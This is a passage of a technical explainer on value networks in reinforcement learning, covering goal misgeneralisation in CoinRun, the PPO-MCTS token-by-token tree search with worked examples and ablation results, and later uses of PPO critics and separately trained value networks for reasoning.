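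Training did little to make the two networks agree here. Every training level ended at the coin, so the agent never saw the far side of the wall, and moving right always brought it closer to the wall, the coin and the reward. PPO learns only from actions the agent has tried, so it does not train the policy to seek high critic values in every state the agent might reach. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, meaning that the policy and the critic tend to learn different solutions when several fit the training data equally well.

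Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in the agent's behaviour. Changing the training objective may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward in training and still misgeneralise in this way. The proof rules this out for an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any level. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

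### Reading an agent's aims from its value network

A value network forecasts reward, and the policy can keep doing whatever earned reward in training after that forecast has dropped. The forecast is therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone who used it that way in CoinRun would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value network had learned the true values.

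A value network is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent chooses its actions by value. An agent that used one-step lookahead on the CoinRun critic, for example, would probably stay near the wall, although it would still miss the coin. In AlphaZero, the policy's priors also influence the choice, and a search that reaches the end of the game can override the value head entirely.

The evidence for a split between policy and critic comes from a single environment, CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues' other experiments, with mazes and with keys and chests, tracked only what the agents did. But CoinRun shows that a policy and its critic can generalise differently even when they share most of a network. A critic can suggest what an agent might be pursuing, such as the wall, and an experimenter can then build a situation where that goal and its rivals require different actions, as with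 the permeable wall.

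## How PPO-MCTS uses the value network to choose each token

In CoinRun, the critic had no influence on the agent after training, and the same is true of most language models trained with PPO. PPO-MCTS, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the critic again in a tree search before every token. For the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the policy alone chooses "bad", but the search chooses "person" and the text ends up positive.

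### Building the tree for one token

Each token receives a step reward r(s, a), the KL penalty from PPO training, −β · log(p/p_ref). The last token also receives the reward model's score for the complete text. AlphaZero's search has no intermediate rewards, so a move's value equals the value of the position it leads to. In PPO-MCTS, the step reward and the discount make a token's value differ from the value of the text it leads to. The tree therefore stores a visit count N(s) and a mean value V̄(s) for each partial text s, and a separate Q(s, a) for each candidate token a.

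The search first runs the policy and the critic on the text written so far, which is the root. It sets the root's N to 1 and its V̄ to the critic's estimate, and it gives every candidate token that same estimate as its starting Q. It then runs S simulations, each with four stages.

1. Select. From the root, take the token with the highest PUCT score, Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)), where s′ is the text with that token added. Repeat from s′ until reaching a text s* that the search has not explored.
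2. Expand. Run the policy on s* and add a branch for each of the k most probable next tokens. The new texts start with N = 0 and V̄ = 0.
3. Evaluate. Run the critic on s*. Set N(s*) to 1, V̄(s*) to the critic's estimate V(s*), and Q(s*, a) to V(s*) for every new branch. If s* is a finished text, use the reward model's score in place of V(s*).
4. Back up. Climb from s* to the root. At each parent s, update the branch a just climbed and then the parent itself:

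Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γV̄(s′)

V̄(s) ← Σ N(s′)Q(s, a) / Σ N(s′)

N(s) ← N(s) + 1

The sums run over all the branches at s, and a token without visits has no weight in them.

Finished texts need special handling, because the critic's output for anything after the end-of-text token is meaningless. When the selection stage reaches a finished text again, the simulation skips expansion and evaluation and goes straight to the backup. An implementation should also add one to the finished text's own visit count. The backup procedure that Liu and colleagues published adds only to the counts of the texts above it, so ending the text would otherwise never get more than one visit.

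After the last simulation, the program chooses a token with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the token's visit count, adds it to the text and starts a new search from there. Choosing by visits is safer than choosing by Q because a single estimate that is far too high raises Q at once, but the token gets further visits only if the texts below it also score well.

### "Bad" against "person"

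The following example uses the prompt above with three candidates, c = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.15. The numbers are invented.

| Token | p | p_ref | Step reward | Critic's value after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| person | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| solution | 0.15 | 0.125 | −0.03 | 0.13 |

PPO has doubled the probability of "person", but "bad" is still by far the most likely token. The critic gives the prompt a value of 0.40, so all three tokens start with Q = 0.40. The next table shows the selection scores at the root and the text that each simulation evaluates.

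| Simulation | Score of "bad" | Score of "person" | Score of "solution" | New text ends in | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | bad | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.61 | person | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.66 | person alone | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 | solution | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.27 | person but | 0.90 |

The first simulation follows the policy and chooses "bad". The critic gives the result a low value, and the backup sets Q for "bad" to 0.03 − 0.13 = −0.10. The second simulation tries "person", whose Q becomes −0.10 + 0.80 = 0.70.

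The third simulation selects "person" again and goes one token deeper. Suppose the policy's candidates there are "alone" (0.5), "but" (0.3) and "in" (0.2), and their step rewards are zero. All three start at Q = 0.80, the critic's value for "person", so the search picks "alone", which has the highest prior. The critic scores "person alone" at only 0.60, which lowers V̄ for "person" to 0.60 and its Q at the root to 0.50.

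In the fifth simulation, "alone" has a score of 0.60 + 0.5 × √2 / 2 = 0.95, and the untried "but" has a score of 0.80 + 0.3 × √2 = 1.22, so the search evaluates "person but" and gets a value of 0.90. V̄ for "person" becomes (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75, and its Q at the root becomes 0.65. The table below gives N, V̄ and Q, in that order, for each token after each simulation.

| After simulation | Root: N, V̄ | bad | person | solution |
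|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.40 |
| 1 | 2, −0.10 | 1, −0.13, −0.10 | 0, 0, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.40 |
| 2 | 3, 0.30 | 1, −0.13, −0.10 | 1, 0.80, 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.40 |
| 3 | 4, 0.30 | 1, −0.13, −0.10 | 2, 0.60, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.40 |
| 4 | 5, 0.25 | 1, −0.13, −0.10 | 2, 0.60, 0.50 | 1, 0.13, 0.10 |
| 5 | 6, 0.39 | 1, −0.13, −0.10 | 3, 0.75, 0.65 | 1, 0.13, 0.10 |

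Below "person", the branch for "alone" ends with N = 1 and V̄ = Q = 0.60. The branch for "but" ends with N = 1 and V̄ = Q = 0.90, and the branch for "in" ends with N = 0, V̄ = 0 and Q = 0.80.

"Person" has three of the five visits, so at τ = 1 the program picks it 60% of the time. It picks "bad" 20% of the time, whereas the policy alone picks "bad" 60% of the time. At τ = 2 the probabilities are 46% for "person" and 27% for each of the other two tokens. As τ approaches zero, the probability of picking "person" approaches 100%.

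Liu and colleagues describe V̄ as the mean of all the evaluations at and below a text, but their formula averages only over the text's branches. In the third simulation, the 0.60 backed up from the next token therefore replaces the critic's own 0.80 for "person". AlphaZero's search would have averaged the two to get 0.70. So with only a few simulations, PPO-MCTS depends more heavily on single evaluations deeper in the tree.

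To get varied texts, Liu and colleagues used two temperatures in the sentiment and toxicity tasks. One applies to the final choice of each token and falls steadily from 2 to zero as the text gets longer. The other, also 2, flattens the policy's priors during expansion, which makes the search more likely to try tokens with lower priors. In the example, it would change the priors from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23.

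### Where an untried token starts

AlphaZero starts every untried move at Q = 0, a reasonable middle value in a game scored from −1 to +1, but PPO's values can be in the tens. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that starting at zero suppressed exploration so strongly that the search did little more than follow the policy's most probable token. They therefore set each token's initial Q to the value network's estimate for the text before it.

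Suppose the prompt and everything after "bad" have a value of 10, and c = 8, as in the sentiment experiments. If untried tokens start at Q = 0, the search tries "bad" first and its Q becomes 10. "Person" still has Q = 0, and its prior of 0.25 adds only 2√N(s) to its score, so the search spends its first 29 simulations on "bad" before trying "person". It would take about 650 simulations to reach a token with a prior of 0.05, but the sentiment experiments ran only 50. If untried tokens start at Q = 10 instead, the search tries "person" on the third simulation.

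Values far below zero cause the opposite problem. An untried token, valued at zero, looks better than any token the search has evaluated, so the search tries nearly every candidate once before it looks deeper. The visit counts are then almost equal and give little information about which token is best.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a task where the model continues negative prompts with positive text. They ran 50 simulations per token with 50 candidates and tried larger values of c to compensate for starting at zero. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a separate language model, and more fluent text scores lower.

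| Starting Q | c | Positive texts | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| value of the text so far | 8 | 86.7% | 0.79 | 3.42 |
| zero | 8 | 78.8% | 0.36 | 2.47 |
| zero | 16 | 79.7% | 0.62 | 2.79 |
| zero | 32 | 74.0% | 0.77 | 3.14 |

The best result with a zero start is 7 points below the standard method, and at the default c, diversity is less than half as high. The low perplexity is consistent with a search that keeps returning to the policy's most likely tokens, which tend to be safe and repetitive. A larger c restores the diversity, but it also gives the priors more weight relative to the critic everywhere in the tree, and at c = 32 the success rate falls. Starting from the text's own value removes the large offset without changing that balance, though c still has to suit the differences between the candidates' values.

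Game programmers have met the same problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that the major programs use different starting values for untried moves. Some use a loss, and others use the parent's running average or that average minus an offset. The choice matters even in long searches, because there are always untried moves deeper in the tree. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cazenave, 2021) compared the options in Go. With 32 evaluations per move, a search using a fixed starting value won only 13% of games against one that started untried moves at the current mean of the position's explored moves. With 256 evaluations, it won less than 2%.

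Cazenave's preferred version keeps adjusting the starting value as results come in, whereas PPO-MCTS fixes it at the critic's first estimate. In the example, that estimate for the prompt, 0.40, was too high. The first Q values of the three tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average 0.13, and by the fourth simulation the root's mean had dropped to 0.30. If "solution" had started at 0.30, its score would have been 0.60, below the 0.67 of "person", and the search would not have visited it.

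### Missing networks and lost settings

PPO-MCTS needs the critic from the end of training, so the engineers who ran the training must have saved it. In the documentation for the training library OpenRLHF, *Checkpointing* lists saving the critic as a separate option for PPO runs. *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*, from the documentation for another library, verl, shows that each checkpoint has separate folders for the policy and the critic, so a developer can easily publish the policy without the critic.

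In *ppo mcts*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues released the method as a plugin that replaces the usual text generation call. It requires decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, and a critic that outputs one number per text. The basic call takes the policy, the critic and a tokenizer, but no reward model or reference policy, so the search has to use approximations.

If the reward model is missing, the critic's estimate for the finished text can replace the final score. PPO doesn't train the critic to match the score at that point, but a critic that began as a copy of the reward model should be fairly close. Liu and colleagues used this approximation even where they had a reward model. In the sentiment and toxicity tasks, they did not want the search to use the reward directly because it was also the measure of success. In a third task, where the model writes background knowledge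 for a question, computing the reward requires the correct answer. The approximation is also necessary if training rescaled the final rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and nobody recorded the constants.

The other approximation replaces Q(s, a) with V̄(s′), which drops the step reward. This is necessary when the reference policy is unavailable, and also under several common PPO settings. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* documents most of these settings in OpenAI's code for its early work on language models.

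Reward whitening rescales all the step rewards in a small batch so that their standard deviation is 1. If a batch held only one 256-token text, with a reward of 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else, the code would turn the final reward into 16.0 and every other reward into −0.06. The critic learns to predict sums of these rescaled rewards, so its values can become large and are no longer on the same scale as a raw KL penalty of 0.1. Each batch has its own scaling factor, so no single factor would undo the rescaling. However, Liu and colleagues turned whitening off for their sentiment models, so something else must have produced the large values in the ablation above.

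Some implementations also clamp the KL term, replacing log(p/p_ref) with zero whenever it is negative. In Hugging Face's example of a three-token response, the logarithms are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. At β = 0.15, the total penalty is 0.04 without clamping and 0.10 with it. Computing Q correctly therefore requires knowing which version the critic was trained on.

Finally, engineers often don't save the value of β at the end of training, which can be far from its starting value. OpenAI's code starts β at 0.15, then raises or lowers it to keep the policy at a target distance from the reference. β can change by about a fifth for every 10,000 texts the policy samples in training.

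Liu and colleagues retrained the sentiment and toxicity models without whitening or an adaptive β so that they could keep the step rewards in the search. Their chatbot had been trained with both, so they dropped the step rewards for it. They warn that dropping these rewards increases the risk of reward hacking, where the search finds text with a mistakenly high score. For example, if PPO has made a token 50 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty at β = 0.15 is 0.59, and a search without step rewards ignores it.

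The approximation keeps part of the KL penalty. The critic learned from returns that included penalties, so its estimates still account for those the policy would incur later in the text. The search omits only the penalties for tokens between the root and the text it evaluates. Even in the exact version, the step reward compares the PPO policy with the reference policy and doesn't depend on how often the search picks a token. A token with a probability of 1% under both policies has a step reward of zero, even if the search picks it every time. In such cases, the main restraint on unusual text is the limit to the k most probable candidates.

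### The cost of each token

Each simulation runs the policy once and the critic once, so if the two networks are the same size, decoding with S simulations per token takes an estimated 2S times as much compute as ordinary decoding. A 20-token continuation with 50 simulations per token takes about 2,000 network passes instead of 20. For the chatbot, with 20 simulations per token and replies of up to 256 tokens, the maximum is about 10,000 passes instead of 256. The estimate leaves out the reference policy, which must also run to supply exact step rewards. If that network is the same size too, the total can approach 3S times the compute of ordinary decoding.

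After choosing a token, the program can reuse part of the tree in its next search. When it picks "person" in the example, it keeps three of the five texts it has evaluated, because they begin with "person". Liu and colleagues calculate that at least S/k evaluations, rounded up, carry over, because the most visited of k tokens must have at least that many visits. They set S equal to k in all their experiments, so only one evaluation is guaranteed to carry over, though they report that the usual number is much higher. Caching the network's internal results for earlier tokens also saves time, but it speeds up ordinary decoding just as much, so the ratio stays the same.

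*TreeBoN* (2024), which uses tree search to make best-of-n sampling faster, criticises PPO-MCTS for not considering efficiency and for the time its backup stage takes. The backup is only a few sums. The larger problem is that each simulation needs the results of the one before, so the program can't evaluate all 50 texts at once, which is the kind of work graphics processors do best. Cazenave tried to get around this in Go by filling in provisional results and collecting several positions before each run of the network. This saved time but weakened play: with eight such batches, the best version won 31% of games against an ordinary search that evaluated 64 positions one at a time. Searching for many prompts in parallel avoids that loss, but it doesn't make any single reply arrive sooner.

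Dropping the tree search saves far more time. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a network that predicts how much longer a text will be and uses it to choose among the policy's top candidates, scoring them all in one call. Decoding took 4.55 times as long as usual when the network scored every token, and 1.90 times as long when it skipped tokens about which the policy was already fairly certain (entropy below 0.5) and scored the remaining 19.5%. The same rule would still have used the critic in the "bad" and "person" example, where the policy's entropy is 0.94, but it would miss cases where the policy is confidently wrong.

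## What PPO-MCTS gained, and how much the value network contributed

In 2023 Liu and colleagues measured what PPO-MCTS gains from its extra computation. They tested it on four tasks with GPT-2-large, T5-large and LLaMA-7B, which are small and old by today's standards. In the sentiment task, they steered text toward positive sentiment and, separately, toward negative sentiment.

| Task | Policy | Simulations per token | Measure | PPO policy alone | PPO-MCTS |
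|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue negative prompts positively | GPT-2-large | 50 | Texts with the desired sentiment | 52.44% | 86.72% |
| Continue positive prompts negatively | GPT-2-large | 50 | Texts with the desired sentiment | 65.28% | 91.09% |
| Avoid toxic text | GPT-2-large | 20 | Average maximum toxicity | 0.1880 | 0.1241 |
| Write background knowledge for questions | T5-large | 10 | Accuracy of the answers | 58.69% | 59.11% |
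| Be a helpful and harmless chatbot | LLaMA-7B | 20 | Average reward | 1.7176 | 1.7532 |

The policy-only baseline used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely candidates whose combined probability reaches a threshold (50% in the knowledge task and 90% in the others).

The improvements in sentiment and toxicity are large. Each prompt got 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens. The toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt, averaged over prompts, fell by 34%. Perplexity and diversity hardly changed in either task.

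The other two gains are small. In the knowledge task, the T5-large model writes a statement about a commonsense question, and a separate model answers the question using the statement. Accuracy is 55.07% with no statement. The policy's statements add 3.62 points, and the search's add 4.04. Liu and colleagues describe the 0.42-point difference as a 12% gain in usefulness. The five validation sets hold about 7,200 questions, so the difference is roughly 30 more correct answers. Accuracy rose on all five sets, by between 0.25 and 0.65 points.

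For the chatbot, the reward rose by 0.036. If the reward model was trained in the standard way on pairs of replies, that difference corresponds to a predicted 50.9% chance that the PPO-MCTS reply is the better one. Human raters favoured PPO-MCTS slightly more, giving it a win rate 5 points higher. But the two methods also chose tokens differently. The policy sampled them, while PPO-MCTS always took the one its search had visited most, and this difference alone could account for a gain of this size.

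### The judge and the reward

The sentiment task uses the same classifier to provide the training reward and to count successes. Liu and colleagues took this setup from *Quark* (2022), a method for training unwanted behaviour out of language models. Google's Perspective API has both roles in the toxicity task, as does the reward model in the chatbot task. The evaluation in the knowledge task is more reliable because accuracy depends on the correct answers.

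In the sentiment and toxicity tasks, the search used the critic's estimates even for finished texts, but the critic had learned from the same scores, including their errors.

Human ratings are therefore the better evidence. Crowdworkers compared 200 pairs of texts for each target sentiment, with three workers per pair, and another 200 pairs for toxicity. The table gives the share of ratings that favoured the policy alone, then the share that favoured PPO-MCTS; the rest were ties.

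| Goal | Closer to the goal | More fluent | More topical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 27% / 49% | 37% / 50% | 44% / 37% |
| Negative sentiment | 29% / 47% | 44% / 34% | 50% / 30% |
| Less toxicity | 19% / 27% | 43% / 43% | 37% / 45% |

The raters also favored PPO-MCTS on sentiment, by 22 points for positive and 18 for negative, about two thirds of its 34- and 26-point leads under the classifier. The comparison is loose, because a rater can prefer one of two texts that the classifier counts as equally positive, but it suggests that most of the gain is real. The toxicity result is less certain, because the margin of error on the 8-point lead is about 9 points, counting each pair once.

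In the sentiment task, raters chose which text was more natural and relevant and followed more logically from the prompt. PPO-MCTS lost by 7 points for positive sentiment and by 20 for negative. The 7-point gap could be chance, but the 20-point gap is too large for that. These results conflict with the claim in Liu and colleagues' introduction that PPO-MCTS maintains topicality. The reward has no term for relevance, and changing the subject is an easy way to change the mood of a text. Avoiding insults rarely requires a change of subject, which may be why topicality did not suffer in the toxicity task.

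The raters also found the negative texts from PPO-MCTS less fluent, although their perplexity was slightly better than the policy's (3.44 against 3.57). Perplexity is a weak substitute for human judgments of fluency here. Readers also can't compare it across papers, since *Quark* reports 15.16 for its own PPO model on nearly the same task.

### Taking the system apart

Liu and colleagues tested many variants on the positive-sentiment task. "Reward model" in the table means the sentiment classifier.

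| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large before PPO | 22.59% | 3.50 | 0.82 |
| Before PPO, reward model picks the best sample | 37.28% | 3.51 | 0.82 |
| PPO policy | 52.44% | 3.57 | 0.82 |
| PPO policy, critic picks the best of 50 | 51.47% | 3.56 | 0.83 |
| PPO policy, reward model picks the best of 50 | 72.16% | 3.58 | 0.82 |
| Tokens weighted by the critic, no search | 62.47% | 4.94 | 0.89 |
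| Search with the reward model | 81.00% | 3.80 | 0.85 |
| Search with the critic (PPO-MCTS) | 86.72% | 3.42 | 0.79 |
| PPO with 4 times more steps | 75.50% | 3.87 | 0.83 |
| PPO with 9 times more steps | 86.34% | 4.12 | 0.82 |
| 4 times more steps, plus search | 96.16% | 3.72 | 0.81 |
| 9 times more steps, plus search | 96.16% | 3.82 | 0.83 |

The clearest test of the critic keeps the search the same and changes only the network that scores the texts. With the critic, the search's success rate is 5.7 points higher than with the reward model, and its texts have lower perplexity. The reward model had an advantage because its own scores determine whether a finished text succeeds. The critic's lead must therefore come from scoring unfinished texts, which it was trained on and the reward model was not. The critic also did better in the chatbot experiment, where search scored 1.7532 with the critic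 and 1.7004 with the reward model, which was slightly below the policy alone.

Still, search with the reward model gains 28.6 points, compared with 34.3 for PPO-MCTS, so anyone who has a reward model but no longer has the critic could get most of the benefit. Tuning the search for the reward model might also narrow the gap, because the exploration constant has to suit the scale of the scores.

Roughly 20 of the 34 points PPO-MCTS gained can be achieved without tree search. Using the reward model to select one of 50 samples raises success to 72.16%. Generating those samples, at 20 tokens each, takes 1,000 network passes, about half as many as PPO-MCTS.

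The classifier that picks the best of the 50 samples also decides whether it counts as positive, so this method fails only when none of the samples is positive. That happened 28% of the time, and no critic could have chosen better from the same samples. PPO-MCTS failed only 13% of the time, so it must sometimes have found a positive continuation where 50 ordinary samples would have contained none. It can do this because it intervenes at every token.

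### When the policy has less influence on the search

Liu and colleagues' tuning runs provide some of the best evidence about the critic. One of the settings they tuned was the temperature applied to the policy's priors inside the tree, where 1 leaves the priors unchanged and higher values flatten them. With 10 simulations per token and a final-choice temperature of 1, raising the prior temperature from 1 to 2 increased the share of positive texts from 67.25% to 84.22%, while perplexity rose only from 2.32 to 2.68.

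The critic was the same in these runs, but results improved by 17 points when the policy had less influence on which tokens the search examined. The policy's preferences had been keeping the search away from tokens that the critic would have rated highly. This comes close to showing directly that the critic's value estimates contained information the policy did not use.

The number of simulations matters too. In the runs below, both temperatures start at 2.

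| Simulations and candidates | Positive texts | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.06% | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 69.00% | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 73.09% | 2.60 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 79.00% | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 82.91% | 3.08 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 86.72% | 3.42 | 0.79 |

With only one candidate, the critic cannot affect the choice, and the program always writes the policy's most probable token. The diversity of 0.04 is what 25 identical texts would give. Of these texts, 64.06% are positive, compared with 52.44% when the policy samples. Always choosing the most probable token therefore gains almost 12 points without a critic, but it removes all variety. Part of the gain from PPO-MCTS may also come from reduced randomness, because its final-choice temperature falls to zero.

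Ten simulations give 27 of the 34 points with a fifth of the compute. Because the numbers of candidates and simulations increase together, these runs can't show whether the later gains come from considering more candidates or from looking further ahead.

### Weighting tokens without a search

The variant without search looks like the value players in chess, and it performed poorly, scoring 62.47% positive with by far the worst perplexity. On the chatbot task the same method scored 0.8945, about half the policy's reward. The method differs from one-step lookahead in two ways, so these results don't show that the critic is useless without a tree.

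At each token, the program takes the policy's 10 most probable candidates, has the critic score them and samples one with probabilities that depend only on the scores. If the critic scores an awkward tenth choice as highly as the obvious first one, the program is equally likely to pick either, which explains the loss of fluency. The sampling also makes limited use of the critic's scores. At a temperature of 1, a token scored 0.5 higher is only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. The temperature falls to zero by the end of the text, so the program follows the critic closely only for the last few tokens.

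A search with the same number of candidates and the same starting temperature for the final choice reached 67.25%, or 84.22% with flattened priors, and its perplexity was about half as high. Ten simulations over ten candidates allow little lookahead, so the advantage over critic-weighted sampling probably comes mostly from combining the critic's values with the policy's probabilities, as the PUCT rule does. A better test without a tree would multiply each token's probability by exp(Q/β), the optimal rule for a single choice under a KL penalty, or always take the candidate with the highest value.

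### Why the critic failed on finished texts

Using the critic to choose among 50 finished texts worked no better than choosing at random (51.47% against 52.44%). It didn't help on negative sentiment either (65.62% against 65.28%), and using it to choose among 20 texts reduced toxicity by only 5%. Yet the same critic guided the search better than the reward model did.

This is probably because PPO never trains the critic on finished texts. For a 20-token continuation, the training inputs range from the prompt alone to the prompt plus 19 tokens, but picking the best of 50 uses only the critic's output after the twentieth token.

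The search mostly evaluates unfinished texts and reaches finished ones only near the end. It also compares texts that share nearly all their words, so many of the critic's errors will affect them equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

If this explanation is right, the 51.47% is weak evidence of what the critic had learned. Reading its value one token earlier, or averaging its values over the whole text, might have made it useful for evaluating complete samples.

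### Were the policies undertrained?

Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment policies for only 100 steps of PPO, a number they chose to match the performance in *Quark*. When they trained the positive policy for 9 times more steps, it reached 86.34% with no search, practically the same as PPO-MCTS. More training would therefore have closed much of the gap between the policy and its critic in the main experiment. Training also uses compute only once, while search multiplies the compute needed for every text.

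Liu and colleagues argue that search is the better way to get higher rewards, because the longer-trained policy has a perplexity of 4.12, against 3.42 with search. These two numbers support their argument, but the decoding rules differ. Always taking the most probable token lowers the original policy's perplexity from 3.57 to 2.22, so a search that becomes less random towards the end of a text will look more fluent for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model, which would have been a better test. For negative sentiment, the policy with 4 times more training succeeded less often than PPO-MCTS, at 83.63%, but was slightly more fluent by this measure, with a perplexity of 3.37.

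But undertraining can't fully explain the gains, because search also helps the longer-trained policies. It removes 72% of the failures of both the original policy and the policy with 9 times more steps. With search, the policy with 4 times more steps reaches a 96.16% success rate at a perplexity of 3.72, which beats the longest-trained policy on both measures. Training beyond that point doesn't raise the success rate with search.

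A result on math problems also suggests that long PPO training leaves room for improvement. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a separately trained value network improved the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already been trained for 2,250 steps of PPO.

### Later uses of PPO critics

Few later researchers had a critic to reuse, because popular training methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) don't have one. They sample several answers to each prompt and use the answers' average reward in place of the critic's estimate. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, point out that this saves memory and computation during training but gives up a network that could check answers afterwards.

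For comparison with their own method, Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO and used its critic to rank finished solutions to MATH500 math problems. This worked, and averaging the critic's values over all the tokens of a solution worked better than using only the last token's value. This fits the explanation for the failure in 2023. The critic still worked less well than their own method, which trains the language model itself to check whether a solution is correct.

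In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed study of what a PPO critic learns. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used no KL penalty or discounting, so the critic's target at every token was whether the answer would be correct. They measured the critic's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The critic they kept, from step 800, reached 0.96 on finished answers from the fully trained policy.

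Part of that score comes from recognising which problems are easy. Decoding requires the critic to rank several attempts at the same problem. The AUC for this ranking, averaged over policies from different stages of training, rose from 0.765 for the earliest critic, after 100 steps, to 0.842 for the best, while ranking the shorter answer first gave 0.583. So a critic need not be bad at scoring finished texts, even after as few steps as Liu and colleagues used. Their result may differ partly because a long solution usually reaches its answer well before the last token, so the final value differs little from the earlier values that PPO did train.

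The results on unfinished answers are less encouraging for a search like PPO-MCTS. After 256 tokens, the critic's overall AUC was already 0.958, but it ranked attempts at the same problem little better than chance. The AUC for attempts at the same problem reached 0.84 only after about 4,096 tokens. A token-by-token search would have to choose between openings for the same problem long before that point. A 20-token sentiment task is much easier, since a single word such as "person" can decide the outcome.

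Li and colleagues also found that the critic gave longer answers lower values, with a correlation of −0.43 among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. When they used the raw value as a reward for further training, the policy stopped reasoning. After they corrected the value for length and reduced it to a pass or a fail, a policy trained on the frozen critic's rewards, without the correct answers, did as well as one trained with PPO on real labels. A decoder that selects answers by raw critic values would have the same bias towards short answers.

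A critic can also be useful without influencing the text. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal and the price of a product. The reward falls as the error grows, so the critic learns to predict how accurate an estimate will be. In one version, training reduced the larger model's average carbohydrate error from 15.37 to 10.42 grams. After training, they kept the critic and used its value as a confidence score for each answer. On both tasks and at both model sizes, this score matched the actual errors better than the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence.

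None of these three studies repeats the token-by-token search with a PPO critic, so the evidence for that use still comes from the 2023 experiments. Researchers who want to search with a value network now often train one separately. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, cite PPO-MCTS as proof that value-guided search can work, but they finish training the policy before fitting a value network to it.

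## Value networks trained afterwards for a finished policy

Training methods such as GRPO leave a policy without a critic, but engineers can still train a value network for it afterwards. They usually freeze the policy, sample many outputs, check which ones succeed, and train a second network to predict success from every prefix (unfinished version) of each output. That network can then steer what the policy writes. Because the policy is frozen, the network learns a fixed target, whereas PPO's critic has to follow a policy that changes with every update.

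### Learning from outcomes

A correct solution of 100 tokens supplies 100 training examples: its first token, its first two tokens, and so on, all labelled correct. If r is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, T is the output's length, and p_t is the network's estimate after token t, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ_t [ r · log p_t + (1 − r) · log(1 − p_t) ]

A single label is weak evidence about a particular prefix, because a good opening can still end in a wrong answer, but the noise averages out over many outputs. Suppose 70% of the outputs that begin in a certain way are correct. An estimate of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, an estimate of 0.9 gives 0.76, and an estimate of 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61. Minimising the loss therefore moves p_t towards the policy's true chance of success from that point.

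In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied this to competition mathematics. DeepSeek models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 solutions to each problem. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it from each point, which gave 56 completions per problem. They dropped the roughly 10% of problems that no completion solved, which left 2.5 million reasoning traces on about 45,000 problems. The larger models supply openings that the small one would seldom write, but the value is always the small model's chance of finishing correctly.

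Wang and colleagues wanted more cuts near the beginning, where success is harder to predict. But their printed formula makes the chance of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, which favors later cuts and puts the average cut 60% of the way through. Either the formula or the explanation must be wrong.

The value network is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a new output layer. It gives the probabilities of a correct answer, a wrong answer, and a response that reaches the 16,384-token limit without finishing. The value is the probability of a correct answer.

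### Blocks and weighted votes

PPO-MCTS runs its critic many times for each token, whereas Wang and colleagues run theirs once per block of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of N generations, their search works as follows.

1. Start N/2 responses to the same problem.
2. For each response, let the policy write two alternative next blocks.
3. Score both with the value network and keep the one with the higher value.
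4. Repeat until every response has ended, then let the responses vote on the answer, each with a weight equal to its final value.

A response has at most four blocks, so the network makes at most four choices per response. In one contest problem, Jen picks four numbers out of ten in a lottery and wins a prize if at least two match the draw. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, which requires four matches, given that she won a prize. One block left out the case of three matches, and its reasoning became muddled and ended at 1/186. The value network gave it 0.009. The alternative block reached the correct answer, 1/115, and received 0.996. Subtler mistakes are harder to detect. In another problem, a block that started from a misreading of the question still received 0.337.

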